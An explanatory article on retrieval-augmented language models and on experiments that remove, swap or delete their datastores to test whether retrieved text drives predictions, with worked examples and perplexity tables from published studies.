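# Removing and swapping datastores to test whether retrieved text drives a language model's predictions

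## What is a datastore, and how does a language model use one?

A datastore is an external collection of text or facts that a language model searches while it makes its predictions. Without a datastore, the model relies only on its weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Adding one gives the model a second possible source for every word it produces, and developers often present the retrieved text as the reason for the output. Since about 2020, researchers have tested this explanation by removing or replacing the datastore, keeping the network the same, and measuring how much the predictions change.

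The network by itself is called a parametric model because its knowledge is stored in its parameters, or weights. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes adding a datastore of documents and a retriever, a search component that turns those documents into a searchable index. When an input arrives, the retriever finds the entries that best match it, and the system predicts from both the input and the retrieved text.

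### Predicting words and scoring the predictions

A language model reads a stretch of text, its context, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. (The units are strictly tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.)

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts an existing text. For each of the N words in the text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, changes the sign and exponentiates:

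perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wₜ | cₜ) )

Here wₜ is the word at position t and cₜ is everything before it. A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

Exact-match accuracy, which suits questions with short answers, is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches a reference answer word for word, usually ignoring details such as capital letters and punctuation. On Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, report 30.4% for a network that answered closed-book, from its weights alone, and 45.5% for a similar network with retrieval. The two networks were trained separately, so we can't infer from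 the gap how either would behave if someone switched its retrieval on or off. The term "exact match" is also used for other tests. On one benchmark, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, count an exact match whenever the right word is among the first five words the model predicts.

### Mixing the output probabilities

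A datastore can connect to a network in four main ways, which differ in where the retrieved material enters. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM), which changes the network's output but not its input.

The datastore was built by running a trained network once over a body of text and saving a key-value pair at every position. The key is the context vector, a list of 1,024 numbers that the network uses to represent the words so far. The value is the word that came next. A training text of 103 million tokens therefore yields 103 million pairs.

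At prediction time the network reads a new context x and produces two things: its own next-word probabilities, p_LM, and a context vector, f(x). A search then finds the stored keys kᵢ that lie closest to f(x), 1,024 of them in the original experiments. Each neighbour receives a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance d from f(x), and the weights are scaled to add up to one, an operation known as a softmax over negative distances. Neighbours with the same next word pool their weights:

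p_kNN(y | x) = Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))) over neighbours whose value is y, divided by the same sum over all neighbours

The final prediction is a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

The interpolation weight λ is the datastore's share of the prediction, so it limits how far the datastore can move any one probability. Khandelwal and colleagues chose λ by testing values on held-out text. The best value was 0.25 when the datastore held the network's own training text, and 0.65 when it held text from a domain the network had not trained on.

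In one of their examples, a Wikipedia article on a singer named Gauthier recounts her operatic debut in Pavia in 1909, "as Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word is *Carmen*. The network alone gave *Carmen* a probability of 0.167. The nearest stored context, from a passage about new operas that Mahler brought to a theatre, also ended in "Bizet's" and was followed by *Carmen*. It had a weight of 0.356. Another neighbour, about a piano piece on themes from Bizet, was followed by *opera* and had a weight of 0.094. A third, about London premieres, added 0.069 for *Carmen*. Counting all the neighbours, the datastore gave *Carmen* a probability of 0.624.

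At λ = 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.25 × 0.624 + 0.75 × 0.167, or about 0.28. The datastore contributes 0.156 of that, more than half. A word that followed none of the retrieved contexts gets nothing from the datastore, so it keeps only three quarters of the probability the network gave it.

### Placing passages in the input

A retrieval-in-context model adds the retrieved text to the network's input, and the network makes its predictions from that combined input. In 2024, Asai and colleagues described this as the widely used approach, and people usually mean some version of it by retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

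Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, give a plain form of it. They cut the datastore into blocks of text and score each block b for its similarity to the input x with BM25, a standard formula based on shared words. The best block, b̂, goes in front of the input, and the network computes

p_LM(y | b̂, x)

in the ordinary way. Suppose the sentence about the singer goes through such a model, and the search returns the passage about Mahler. The network now reads that passage, with the words "Bizet's *Carmen*" in it, and then the unfinished sentence. It produces one set of probabilities for the next word. *Carmen* will probably rank high. It may rank high because the passage contains it, or because the weights already link Micaela and Bizet to that opera, and the single number that comes out does not separate the two.

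The arrangement is much the same when the input includes a question. In an example from *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), the input contains a one-line document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, followed by a question asking for Uganda's capital. A capable network could answer with or without the document.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks and retrieved several for each input. They joined each chunk to the input separately, ran the network on every combination, and averaged the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to chunks that the retriever scored higher. This average resembles the kNN-LM's mixture, but every term is the network's output for the input and a chunk, so none comes from the datastore alone.

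The two designs differ mainly in where the datastore acts. As Min and colleagues state, it acts on the output distribution in a kNN-LM, and only on the network's input in a retrieval-in-context model. A kNN-LM therefore shows how much each neighbour contributed, as with the 0.156 for *Carmen*. (Min and colleagues use λ for the network's share, so λ and 1 − λ are swapped in their formula.) In a retrieval-in-context model, the passage has no separate term in the output. Its effect depends on the network, which may copy it, combine it with information stored in the weights, or ignore it.

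The contrast has a limit, since a kNN-LM also needs its network to compute the vectors that determine which neighbours are close. After that step, the datastore's contribution is simple arithmetic.

A kNN-LM needs a lot of storage because it keeps a vector for every token in its datastore. Borgeaud and colleagues put the total at 15 terabytes for the four billion tokens of Wikipedia. Retrieval-in-context needs far less storage and works even with a model whose internals the user cannot access.

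### Extra attention layers and explicit lookups

Borgeaud and colleagues built a third kind of system, RETRO, which feeds retrieved text into the middle of the network through attention, the operation that lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. RETRO splits its input into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it retrieves similar chunks from the datastore, along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its source. A small second network, the encoder, turns the retrieved text into vectors. From the sixth layer on, every third block of the main network has an additional attention layer that lets the tokens of the following chunk draw on those vectors. The first chunk of a text is processed without retrieved text because there is no earlier chunk to search with.

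This design works with very large datastores, up to 1.75 trillion tokens in the original experiments. The added layers need training, but they can be added to an existing network while its old weights stay frozen. The retrieved text affects the output only through the network's own computation, as it does when passages are placed in the input.

In the fourth design, the model queries the datastore for a particular fact. Zhao and colleagues call their systems large memory language models, and later work calls them limited memory language models. Their datastore holds 54.6 million facts, each made up of an entity, a relation and a value. While writing about Napoleon, the model can produce a special marker followed by a query for, say, his place of birth. The system finds the closest stored entry and pastes its value (Ajaccio) into the text, and the model continues from there. If no entry is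 similar enough, the lookup fails. Training discourages these models from memorising the values they look up, which makes them an unusual case in removal experiments. The value still acts through the network's context, but it arrives as one short fact at the point in the sentence where it is used, and a log of the query and its result shows what the model received.

### Retrieved text as an explanation

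Developers of these systems have said that visible retrieval makes them more transparent. Borgeaud and colleagues argue that inspecting or modifying the neighbours RETRO uses can give insight into its outputs. Min and colleagues write that both kNN-LMs and retrieval-in-context models offer "inherent attributions". The kNN-LM formula supports this claim, at least for the datastore's share of the prediction, but in a retrieval-in-context model the retrieved passage shows only what text was available to the network.

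Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer in its weights and attached a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

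They then looked for the pattern in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval. They took a short phrase from one of the model's answers, appended it to a passage that the answer had not cited for it, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was unrelated, and in 57% when the model had originally identified it as relevant but not cited it.

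Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control run that left the phrase out, and found lower rates. Their 7-billion-parameter model moved its citation to a retrieved but uncited passage in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9% on questions about web text. The two studies used different models, chose the phrase differently and counted different answers, so 57% is better read as a high result from one set-up than as a typical rate. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead.

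Evidence from inside a network supports the same conclusion. Van Dort and Heuss swapped internal signals between runs of Llama-3.1-8B that had a relevant document and runs that had an irrelevant one. The model's tendency to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The internal representation of the answer was not a main factor. They identified these factors using short, uniform prompts in a single model, so the mechanism may differ with other prompts or models.

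A change in the citation does not show where the answer came from, so the Ledger answer may still have come from the Ledger article. A correct answer does not show its source either. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) notes that a model can still answer correctly after someone deletes the fact from its datastore, and that the answer may then come from the weights or from another entry.

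A model can draw on both retrieved text and its own weights within a single phrase. Lewis and colleagues had their model write a quiz clue about Hemingway and tracked how relevant each retrieved document was to each word. The document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* stood out at the word "Sun", but no document stood out for the rest of the title. A version of the network without retrieval completed the title when given "The Sun". On Natural Questions, their model also correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer.

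Wallat and colleagues derive two checks from their definition. First, adding irrelevant documents should not change a faithful citation. The planted phrases test this. Second, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or rely on other evidence or its own memory. Finding out which happens requires changing what the model can retrieve and running it again.

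## What can removing or replacing a datastore show?

Testing whether retrieved text caused an answer requires running a model at least twice with the same weights and input, changing only the datastore. Comparing two separately trained models can't isolate the datastore's effect, because training with a datastore also changes what the weights contain.

There are three ways to change the datastore. Removal means running the model with no datastore, or with retrieval switched off, and shows what the model can do with its weights alone. A swap replaces the datastore with another one and shows whether the output depends on the content of the retrieved text. Deletion takes out some entries while retrieval stays on. It suits questions about a single fact or document, but the results are harder to interpret because the search usually returns other entries in place of the deleted ones.

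### Reading removal and swap together

Removing a datastore and swapping it for another are more informative together than either test alone. Suppose the new datastore supports a different answer from the old one. Each test can then change the output or leave it unchanged, so there are four possible combinations of results.

| Does removal change the output? | Does the swap change the output? | Interpretation |
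|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The retrieved text drives the output. |
| No | Yes | The model uses the text, but its weights can replace it (compensation). |
| Yes | No | Having some text matters more than what it says. |
| No | No | The text is idle, or the model overrides it. |

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, provide a simple illustration of compensation. They gave four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question, such as what the capital of France is. When the document states that the capital is Paris, the answer is "Paris". When it states that the capital is Tokyo, the answer is "Tokyo". When the document is a sentence about snow melting on hills, the answer is "Paris" again, this time from the weights. An experimenter who tried only the true sentence and the one about snow would get "Paris" twice, and might conclude that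 the model ignores its documents. (Afendulev and colleagues told the models to follow a relevant document even against their own knowledge, and kept only the runs with the expected answers. The example shows what the pattern looks like, and says little about how common it is.)

The same logic holds for any system with a backup. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates it with an imaginary circuit in which a component C is on whenever A or B is on. Knocking out either A or B alone has no effect, because the other keeps C on. To see what A can do, an experimenter has to start with both off and restore A. Here A is the datastore and B is the weights. Experimenters can't easily remove facts about France from the weights, but they can choose facts that the weights can't contain, such as invented ones or events from after the model's training, and test whether adding the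 text produces the answer.

Some questions require both a fact from the datastore and a fact the model learned in training. Removing or swapping the datastore breaks the answer to such a question, which puts the case in the first row of the table, even though the answer also depends on the learned fact. "The text drives the output" therefore means only that the output depends on the text, which may not be enough to produce the output by itself.

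If the new datastore contains the same fact as the old one, the answer will stay the same after the swap even though it depends on the retrieved text, and it will look as if any text would have produced it. The new text therefore has to disagree with the old text on the point being tested, and the model has to receive it. A swap can change millions of entries without changing the few that the search returns for a given question, so an unchanged answer means little without a log of what the search returned.

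That log also shows whether the retrieved text was idle or overridden. It was idle if the passages in both runs had nothing to do with the question, and overridden if the new passage named Tokyo and the model still answered "Paris".

How the output changes also matters. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo" when the text does, that is strong evidence that the text's content influenced the answer. A refusal, or a wrong answer that appears nowhere in the new text, shows only that the swap disturbed the model. When Afendulev and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter OLMo model an irrelevant fact, only 81–82% of runs came out as expected, and most of the others were refusals.

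### An unfamiliar state without retrieval

Removing the datastore takes away information, but it can also put the model in a condition that never occurred in training. A model that was always trained with retrieved text may perform badly without it for reasons unrelated to the missing facts.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe this problem for experiments that switch off parts of a network. They argue that the damage comes partly from losing the information the part carried and partly from the value that replaces it. They call the second source spoofing. The replacement value may make the network treat the input as a different input, or it may clash with the rest of the computation and produce internal states that never occurred in training.

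They tested this on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which the model has to work out who received an apple. They replaced single components with either zero or the constant that did the least harm. Neither value carries information about the sentence, so both replacements lose the same information. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zero did. They argue that spoofing caused the rest of the damage from zero. The proportion doesn't transfer to datastores, because these components were internal parts of a network, but suddenly cutting off a retrieval connection is the same kind of intervention.

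Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) provide more direct evidence in *More Room for Language*. They trained three small networks, of 8.5, 28 and 98 million parameters, to fill in masked words. An attached encoder gave each network a paraphrase of the complete passage, to simulate a perfect retriever. They then disconnected the encoder and tested the networks on LAMBADA, where the word to be predicted depends on a long stretch of text. Accuracy was 0%, 0% and 23%, respectively.

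Next, they put a simple linear layer where each retrieval connection had been and trained only these new layers. Accuracy rose to 19%, 26% and 38%. The networks had no retrieved text with or without the new layers, so the low scores without them came largely from the broken connection. Someone who saw only the two scores of 0% would have concluded that those networks depended completely on retrieval.

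A patch changes the model slightly, so it might add knowledge of its own. Samuel and colleagues checked this by patching networks that had never used retrieval, where a patch that adds no knowledge should make no difference. They concluded that the patch adds none. Further training on a task also removes the handicap that the patch corrects. After training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the largest network scored 89.7 both with and without the patch. But that training changes the weights, so the comparison no longer involves one fixed model.

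Other designs try to give the model a familiar input in place of retrieved text. *BRENT* (2023) describes a Norwegian model with a "null document", a block of numbers that starts at zero and that training adjusts along with the weights. It was meant for cases where the model needs no retrieval, but it didn't seem to serve that purpose, and its benefit was questionable. A neutral sentence, like the one about snow, takes less work to set up. It fills the empty place and can match the original document in length, but the refusals show that irrelevant text can have effects of its own.

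One can also measure the side effects and subtract them. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) compares two edits of the same size to the retrieved text. One masks the correct answer, and the other uses the same mask on a different stretch of text. The drop caused by the first edit, minus the drop caused by the second, estimates what the presence of the answer contributed. Any harm from the mask itself should occur in both runs and cancel out.

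This problem is most serious for networks trained with a retrieval connection. A model that takes passages in its input has usually seen plenty of inputs without them, although the wording around the passages can still cause trouble. In *CUE-R*, for example, Jain and Vedam (2026) told their models to answer only from the supplied passages, an instruction that makes no sense once the passages are gone. The problem hardly arises for the original nearest-neighbour language model, because Khandelwal and colleagues trained the network without a datastore, and removing the datastore returns the network to that condition.

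### Limits built into the kNN-LM

The kNN-LM has a second advantage for these tests. Its formula determines in advance how much removal can do. Removal is the same as setting λ, the datastore's share, to zero. Subtracting the network's probability for a word y from the mixed probability gives the effect of the datastore:

p(y | x) − p_LM(y | x) = λ · ( p_kNN(y | x) − p_LM(y | x) )

This equation is exact because the datastore is used only after the network has finished its calculation, so the context vector f(x) and the probability p_LM are the same in both runs. Since p_kNN and p_LM both lie between 0 and 1, removing the datastore can change the probability of any word by at most λ. Swapping datastores while keeping λ fixed changes that probability by λ times the difference between their p_kNN values, so this change is also at most λ.

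One example in Khandelwal and colleagues comes close to this limit. A passage on Anzac Day stops after saying that thousands of people gather "to", and the next word is *honour*. The network alone gave *honour* a probability of 0.025. The datastore contained a nearly identical passage, and retrieval gave the word a probability of 0.995. At λ = 0.25, the mixed probability is about 0.27, so removing the datastore would lower it by about 0.24.

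The datastore can hurt a prediction much less than it can help one. It lowers a word's probability by at most λ · p_LM, when the word follows none of the retrieved contexts. The probability of *honour* would then fall from 0.025 to about 0.019.

This gives a limit for perplexity as well. Since p_kNN is never negative, the mixed probability of the correct word is always at least (1 − λ) · p_LM. Taking logarithms, each word's log-probability can fall by at most −log(1 − λ). The average over a whole text can't fall by more than that either, and exponentiating gives

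perplexity with the datastore ≤ perplexity of the network alone / (1 − λ)

The worst possible datastore would multiply a network's perplexity by 1.33 at λ = 0.25 and by 2.86 at λ = 0.65. A perplexity of 20 could therefore rise to about 27 or 57, but only if the correct word never appeared among the neighbours.

There is no such limit on the factor by which a datastore can help. Dividing the mixed probability by the network's own gives (1 − λ) + λ · p_kNN / p_LM, which grows without bound as p_LM approaches zero. The Anzac Day datastore multiplied the probability of *honour* by more than ten. A small rise in perplexity with a useless datastore is therefore no evidence that the model makes little use of its datastore, because the formula would have kept the damage small in any case.

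The choice of λ also determines whether the datastore can change the model's top word. If the network alone gives one word a probability that is higher than another's by m, the datastore can reverse their order only if m is less than λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.25, this threshold is one third, so no datastore can displace a top word that leads every other word by more than 33 percentage points. At λ = 0.5 or above, a datastore can in principle reverse any ordering. An experiment that records only the top word may therefore find no change from removing or swapping the datastore, even though both interventions changed the probabilities.

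These formulas apply to one prediction at a time, with the same preceding words in both runs. Perplexity meets this condition because it is measured on a fixed text. When the model writes freely, the two runs may produce different words, and their contexts differ from then on.

### A worked example

Min and colleagues show a passage from the sixth Harry Potter novel that breaks off after "a mass breakout from". The next word is *Azkaban*, the wizards' prison. Their datastore returned a passage from the fourth novel in which a character recalls the order to send him to Azkaban.

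In an invented example, the network alone gives *Azkaban* a probability of 0.02, λ is 0.25, and the search returns three neighbours with weights of 5, 3 and 2 before scaling. Only the first neighbour is followed by *Azkaban*, so the datastore's probability for the word is 5/10, or 0.5. The mixed probability is then 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.14.

| Condition | p_kNN(*Azkaban*) | Final probability |
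|---|---|---|
| Original datastore | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Removal | none | 0.02 |
| Swap to a datastore without the word | 0 | 0.015 |
| Deletion of the top neighbour, with a fourth moving up | 0.23 | 0.073 |

Removing the datastore and swapping it both lower the probability of *Azkaban* sharply, so the retrieved text drives this prediction. After the swap, the new neighbours still make up a quarter of the prediction, but all of that quarter goes to other words. The probability of *Azkaban* is therefore 0.015, three quarters of the 0.02 it has after removal. Replacing a datastore with an irrelevant one thus lowers the probability slightly more than removing it does.

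### Deletion and refilling

In the last row of the table, the search still returns three neighbours after the top one is deleted, because the next closest entry moves up. That entry is also followed by *Azkaban* and has a weight of 1.5, so the weights are now 3, 2 and 1.5. The datastore's probability for *Azkaban* is 1.5/6.5, or 0.23, and the mixed probability is about 0.073.

The deleted neighbour had contributed 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to the original prediction, but the probability fell by only 0.067 because the fourth entry, which replaced it, made up the rest. If the fourth entry had been followed by a different word, the probability would have dropped to 0.015, as it did in the swap. The effect of deleting an entry therefore depends on what else is in the datastore, and a small effect may mean only that a close substitute remains.

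Khandelwal and colleagues always retrieve 1,024 neighbours, so deleting one brings in another. The replacement is no closer than the most distant remaining neighbour, and with so many neighbours it will often carry little weight. Rescaling the weights has a bigger effect. In another of their examples, on the first New Zealand rugby team to tour Britain, one neighbour held 0.998 of the weight and all the others shared the remaining 0.002. If someone deleted that neighbour, the formula would scale up the others' weights until they again added to one. These poor matches would then control the datastore's full share of the prediction, because the kNN-LM cannot reduce that share, λ, when the neighbours are bad.

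Min and colleagues write that data removed from the datastore is guaranteed not to contribute to any prediction. This guarantee holds for the deleted entry but not for the information in it, which other entries may also contain.

Raeesi and Roed based their audit on this distinction. They tested the same model on each fact in three conditions: with the full datastore, with the fact deleted and retrieval on, and with the fact deleted and retrieval off. A correct answer with retrieval off must come from the weights. If the model answers correctly after the deletion only when retrieval is on, something else in the datastore supplied the answer.

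In one case, the researchers deleted the entry that gives Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. Another entry, on the seat of the US government, remained, and the model still answered "Washington, D.C." In another case, the closest remaining entry gave New York as the largest city, and the model named New York as the capital. Retrieving another entry in place of the deleted one can therefore hide the effect of the deletion, or add an error that the missing fact alone would not have caused. This was especially likely in their set-up because the search returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query.

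In a retrieval-in-context model, what deleting a passage shows depends on where the deletion takes place. If someone deletes the passage from the index, the next-ranked passage takes its place in the input, so the deletion tests whether the rest of the datastore can make up for its absence. If someone deletes it from the list of retrieved passages after the search, nothing replaces it, and the deletion tests whether the model needs the passage when it still has the others. Jain and Vedam used the second method, which left their models with four passages instead of five.

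### Retuning λ for each datastore

The limits above assume that λ stays the same. Experimenters often retune it for each datastore. This is sensible if the aim is the best performance, but it means that a swap changes both the datastore and λ.

Min and colleagues tuned λ separately for eight kinds of text and got values from 0.2 for computer code and books to 0.7 for news and clinical notes. (Their notation is reversed, but these figures are probably the datastore's share, since the datastore helped most on the texts with the highest values.) They also retuned the number of neighbours, from 128 to 32,768, and a scaling factor for the distances. For a set of classification tasks, they tuned the choice of datastore as well. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best λ rises with the size of the datastore, so comparing small and large datastores, each at its best setting, has the same problem.

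The Azkaban example shows the size of the distortion. If λ rises from 0.25 to 0.65 with the original datastore, the probability of *Azkaban* rises from 0.14 to 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.02, or about 0.33. The probability more than doubles even though the retrieved text is the same.

When both the datastore and λ change, the total effect splits into two parts. Write A for the old datastore and B for the new one:

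p_B − p_A = λ_A · ( p_kNN,B − p_kNN,A ) + ( λ_B − λ_A ) · ( p_kNN,B − p_LM )

The first part is the effect of the new text at the old setting, and the second is the effect of the new setting. Only the first belongs in the four-result table.

Retuning λ can also hide harm. If the new datastore is useless, tuning will push λ towards zero, and the swap will look the same as removal. With λ held at its old value, the same datastore would visibly worsen the predictions, up to the limit of 1/(1 − λ). But a value chosen for one datastore may suit another poorly. Reporting results for several values of λ avoids having to choose between retuning it and keeping it fixed.

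### Why text in the input has no fixed share

For a retrieval-in-context model, the effect of removal on a word y is

p_LM(y | b̂, x) − p_LM(y | x)

where b̂ is the retrieved passage and x is the rest of the input. This looks like the kNN-LM formula, but both terms are full outputs of the network, from two different inputs. There is no λ to cap the difference, so a single passage can take a word from near certainty to almost nothing, or leave its probability unchanged. A misleading passage can raise perplexity without limit. The only way to find the size of the effect is to run the model both ways. This also applies to RETRO.

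The number of runs needed to test every combination of passages grows quickly. Five passages can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and 98 sentences in about 3 × 10²⁹. *ContextCite* (2024) instead runs the model on a random selection of combinations and fits a surrogate, a simple formula that adds up one score per sentence to predict how probable the original output remains. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough for a useful fit because only a few sentences mattered. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same framework and judges a surrogate by how faithfully it predicts the effects of removing sources. The scores are estimates, unlike the 0.125 in the Azkaban example, which is an exact share.

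A sum of separate scores also works poorly when one passage can substitute for another. Jain and Vedam took 51 questions for which the search had returned two supporting passages, and removed the first, the second, or both. In 13.7% of these cases, the model succeeded with either passage removed but failed with both removed. One question asked for the name of a book series, and the search had returned an article on the *Animorphs* series and another on one of its books, *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The answer stayed the same with either article present, but the model named a different series when both were removed. An additive formula fitted to that pattern would credit each article with about half of the effect, although removing either one alone has no effect.

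## What happens when a subject area's text is added to or taken out of the datastore?

Experimenters can limit compensation by testing a subject area that the network's training text did not cover. They build a datastore from text in that area, then compare the model's perplexity on new text from the same area with and without the datastore.

### Books and law

In 2019, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a network of 247 million parameters on about 2.9 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on books. Adding a datastore of 0.7 billion tokens from other books lowered its perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47. A network of the same design that had trained on those other books scored 11.89 without a datastore.

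The gain on the test text is 14.4 points, although the caption of the results table gives it as 23. The 23 points are the difference between the two networks without datastores (34.84 minus 11.89), so the datastore closed a little under two thirds of that gap. At the best value of λ, 0.65, the Wikipedia network still supplied 35% of every prediction, and its predictions for books were poor.

When the network and the datastore both covered Wikipedia, retrieval worked better than further training. A network trained on 100 million tokens scored 19.59. Searching a datastore of three billion tokens lowered this to 13.73, which was better than the 15.17 scored by a network trained on all three billion. Retrieval could thus replace further training on a kind of text that the network already handled well, but on an unfamiliar kind it fell well short of training, though it still helped a great deal.

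Adding legal text lowered perplexity much more. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) gave a network trained on news a datastore of 19 million tokens of legal text. Alon, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* and report that perplexity fell from 106.56 to 12.34, so removing the datastore makes perplexity more than eight times as high. (The original paper has 106.25 and 12.32 in one table, and 106.56 and 12.64 in another.) The best λ was 0.9, the highest value He and colleagues tried, so the network's own prediction had a weight of only 0.1.

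The datastore also gave the correct word at least as much probability as the network did in 76% of cases. The figure was 39% for a Wikipedia network searching its own training text.

Legal text is a favourable case for retrieval because it is repetitive. Alon and colleagues found that 62% of the five-token sequences in the law validation text also occurred in the text behind the datastore, compared with 21% for the Wikipedia benchmark. Some of the gain from retrieval probably comes from completing stock phrases.

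The legal datastore matters much less once the network has trained on the same text, because the weights can then compensate for its absence. When Alon and colleagues trained the news network further on those 19 million tokens, its perplexity without a datastore was 8.61. Adding a datastore rebuilt with the new network's vectors lowered perplexity to 7.93. That is a reduction of 8%, compared with 88% for the network that had not trained on the legal text.

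Shrinking a datastore can do more harm than the datastore's overlap with the test text would suggest. He et al. merged entries that had the same next word and similar contexts, which shrank each datastore by 40%. This raised perplexity by 0.7 points on law and by 0.2 on the Wikipedia benchmark. They suspect that the law datastore, which is less than a fifth the size of the Wikipedia one, has fewer redundant entries.

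### Wikipedia or the domain's own text?

These experiments don't show whether a datastore on another subject would have helped as much. To test that, Bhardwaj, Polovets and Sunkara (2022) swapped datastores on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 in *Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models*. They compared a datastore of a billion Wikipedia tokens with one containing text from the domain under test. The table gives the perplexity in each case.

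| Test text | No datastore | Wikipedia datastore | Domain datastore | Entries in domain datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (XSum) | 22.45 | 21.64 | 17.01 | 99.5 million |
| News (XL-Sum) | 24.87 | 24.03 | 19.39 | 100 million |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 22.15 | 19.19 | 14.71 | 1.0 million |
| Scientific papers | 56.83 | 53.03 | 24.38 | 77.3 million |
| Literature (BookSum) | 21.15 | 20.50 | 20.60 | 4.5 million |
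| Conversations (SAMSum) | 46.86 | 46.27 | 39.99 | 0.4 million |
| Government reports | 19.32 | 18.99 | 14.87 | 10.5 million |

The datastore's subject had more effect than its size. The domain datastore did better than the Wikipedia datastore in six of the seven domains, although the Wikipedia datastore was at least ten times as large and, for conversations, about 2,500 times as large. On scientific papers, the domain's own text lowered perplexity by 32 points, compared with 4 for Wikipedia.

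Bhardwaj and colleagues retuned λ and the number of neighbours for each run, so more than the datastore changed between runs. The retuning may be why Wikipedia never made the predictions worse.

They also tested each datastore almost on its own, with λ at 0.9999. On scientific papers, Wikipedia scored 513 and the domain text 88. On science questions the order reversed, with Wikipedia at 47 and the domain text at 58, even though the domain text did much better in the normal mixture. With λ that high, a word that follows none of the neighbours gets almost no probability, which penalises a small datastore heavily. In the mixture, the network gives probability to words that the datastore misses.

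Literature is the exception, where the Wikipedia datastore did very slightly better than the datastore of other literary texts. The small size of the literary datastore can't be the whole reason, since the conversation datastore was even smaller and easily beat Wikipedia. One literary work may contain little that helps predict the wording of another, beyond what GPT-2 had already learned.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested both datastores together only after adapting GPT-2 to each domain, which they did by training small additional layers on the domain's text. Comparing runs of the adapted network shows what happens when one source drops out of a combined datastore:

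- Without Wikipedia, perplexity changed by less than 0.3 points in five domains. It rose from 12.15 to 12.88 on science questions and from 19.72 to 20.22 on literature.
- Without the domain text, it rose in six domains, for instance from 17.85 to 24.42 on scientific papers and from 15.20 to 18.42 on XSum news. On literature it did not change.

The adaptation reduced the effect of the datastores, as the extra training on law had. For conversations, the domain datastore lowered perplexity by 6.9 points in the original GPT-2 but by only 0.8 in the adapted model.

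### SILO and restricted text

In 2023, Min and colleagues used this arrangement to address legal problems with training data. Developers face lawsuits for training on copyrighted text, and they can't reliably remove a book from a network's weights after training. The European Union's data-protection law also gives people a right to have their data erased, which could require retraining a network after each request. Min and colleagues therefore trained their model, SILO, only on low-risk text, such as public-domain documents and permissively licensed code. They put high-risk text, such as copyrighted books, news and medical notes, in a datastore, where developers can delete a single document at any time.

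Min and colleagues don't claim that keeping protected text in the datastore removes the legal risk. The model can still copy that text, and using it may still require permission.

The low-risk text is also very uneven. The version of SILO in the main experiments has 1.3 billion parameters, and its training text of about 100 billion tokens consists of 59% computer code and 27% legal documents. Most everyday subjects are therefore unfamiliar to it. The comparison model is Pythia, a network of 1.4 billion parameters that trained on the Pile, a broad collection made up largely of restricted text. Min and colleagues built a separate datastore for each of eight domains and measured perplexity:

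| Test text | SILO, no datastore | SILO as kNN-LM | SILO with retrieval in context | Pythia, no datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 33.7 | 23.0 |
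| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |

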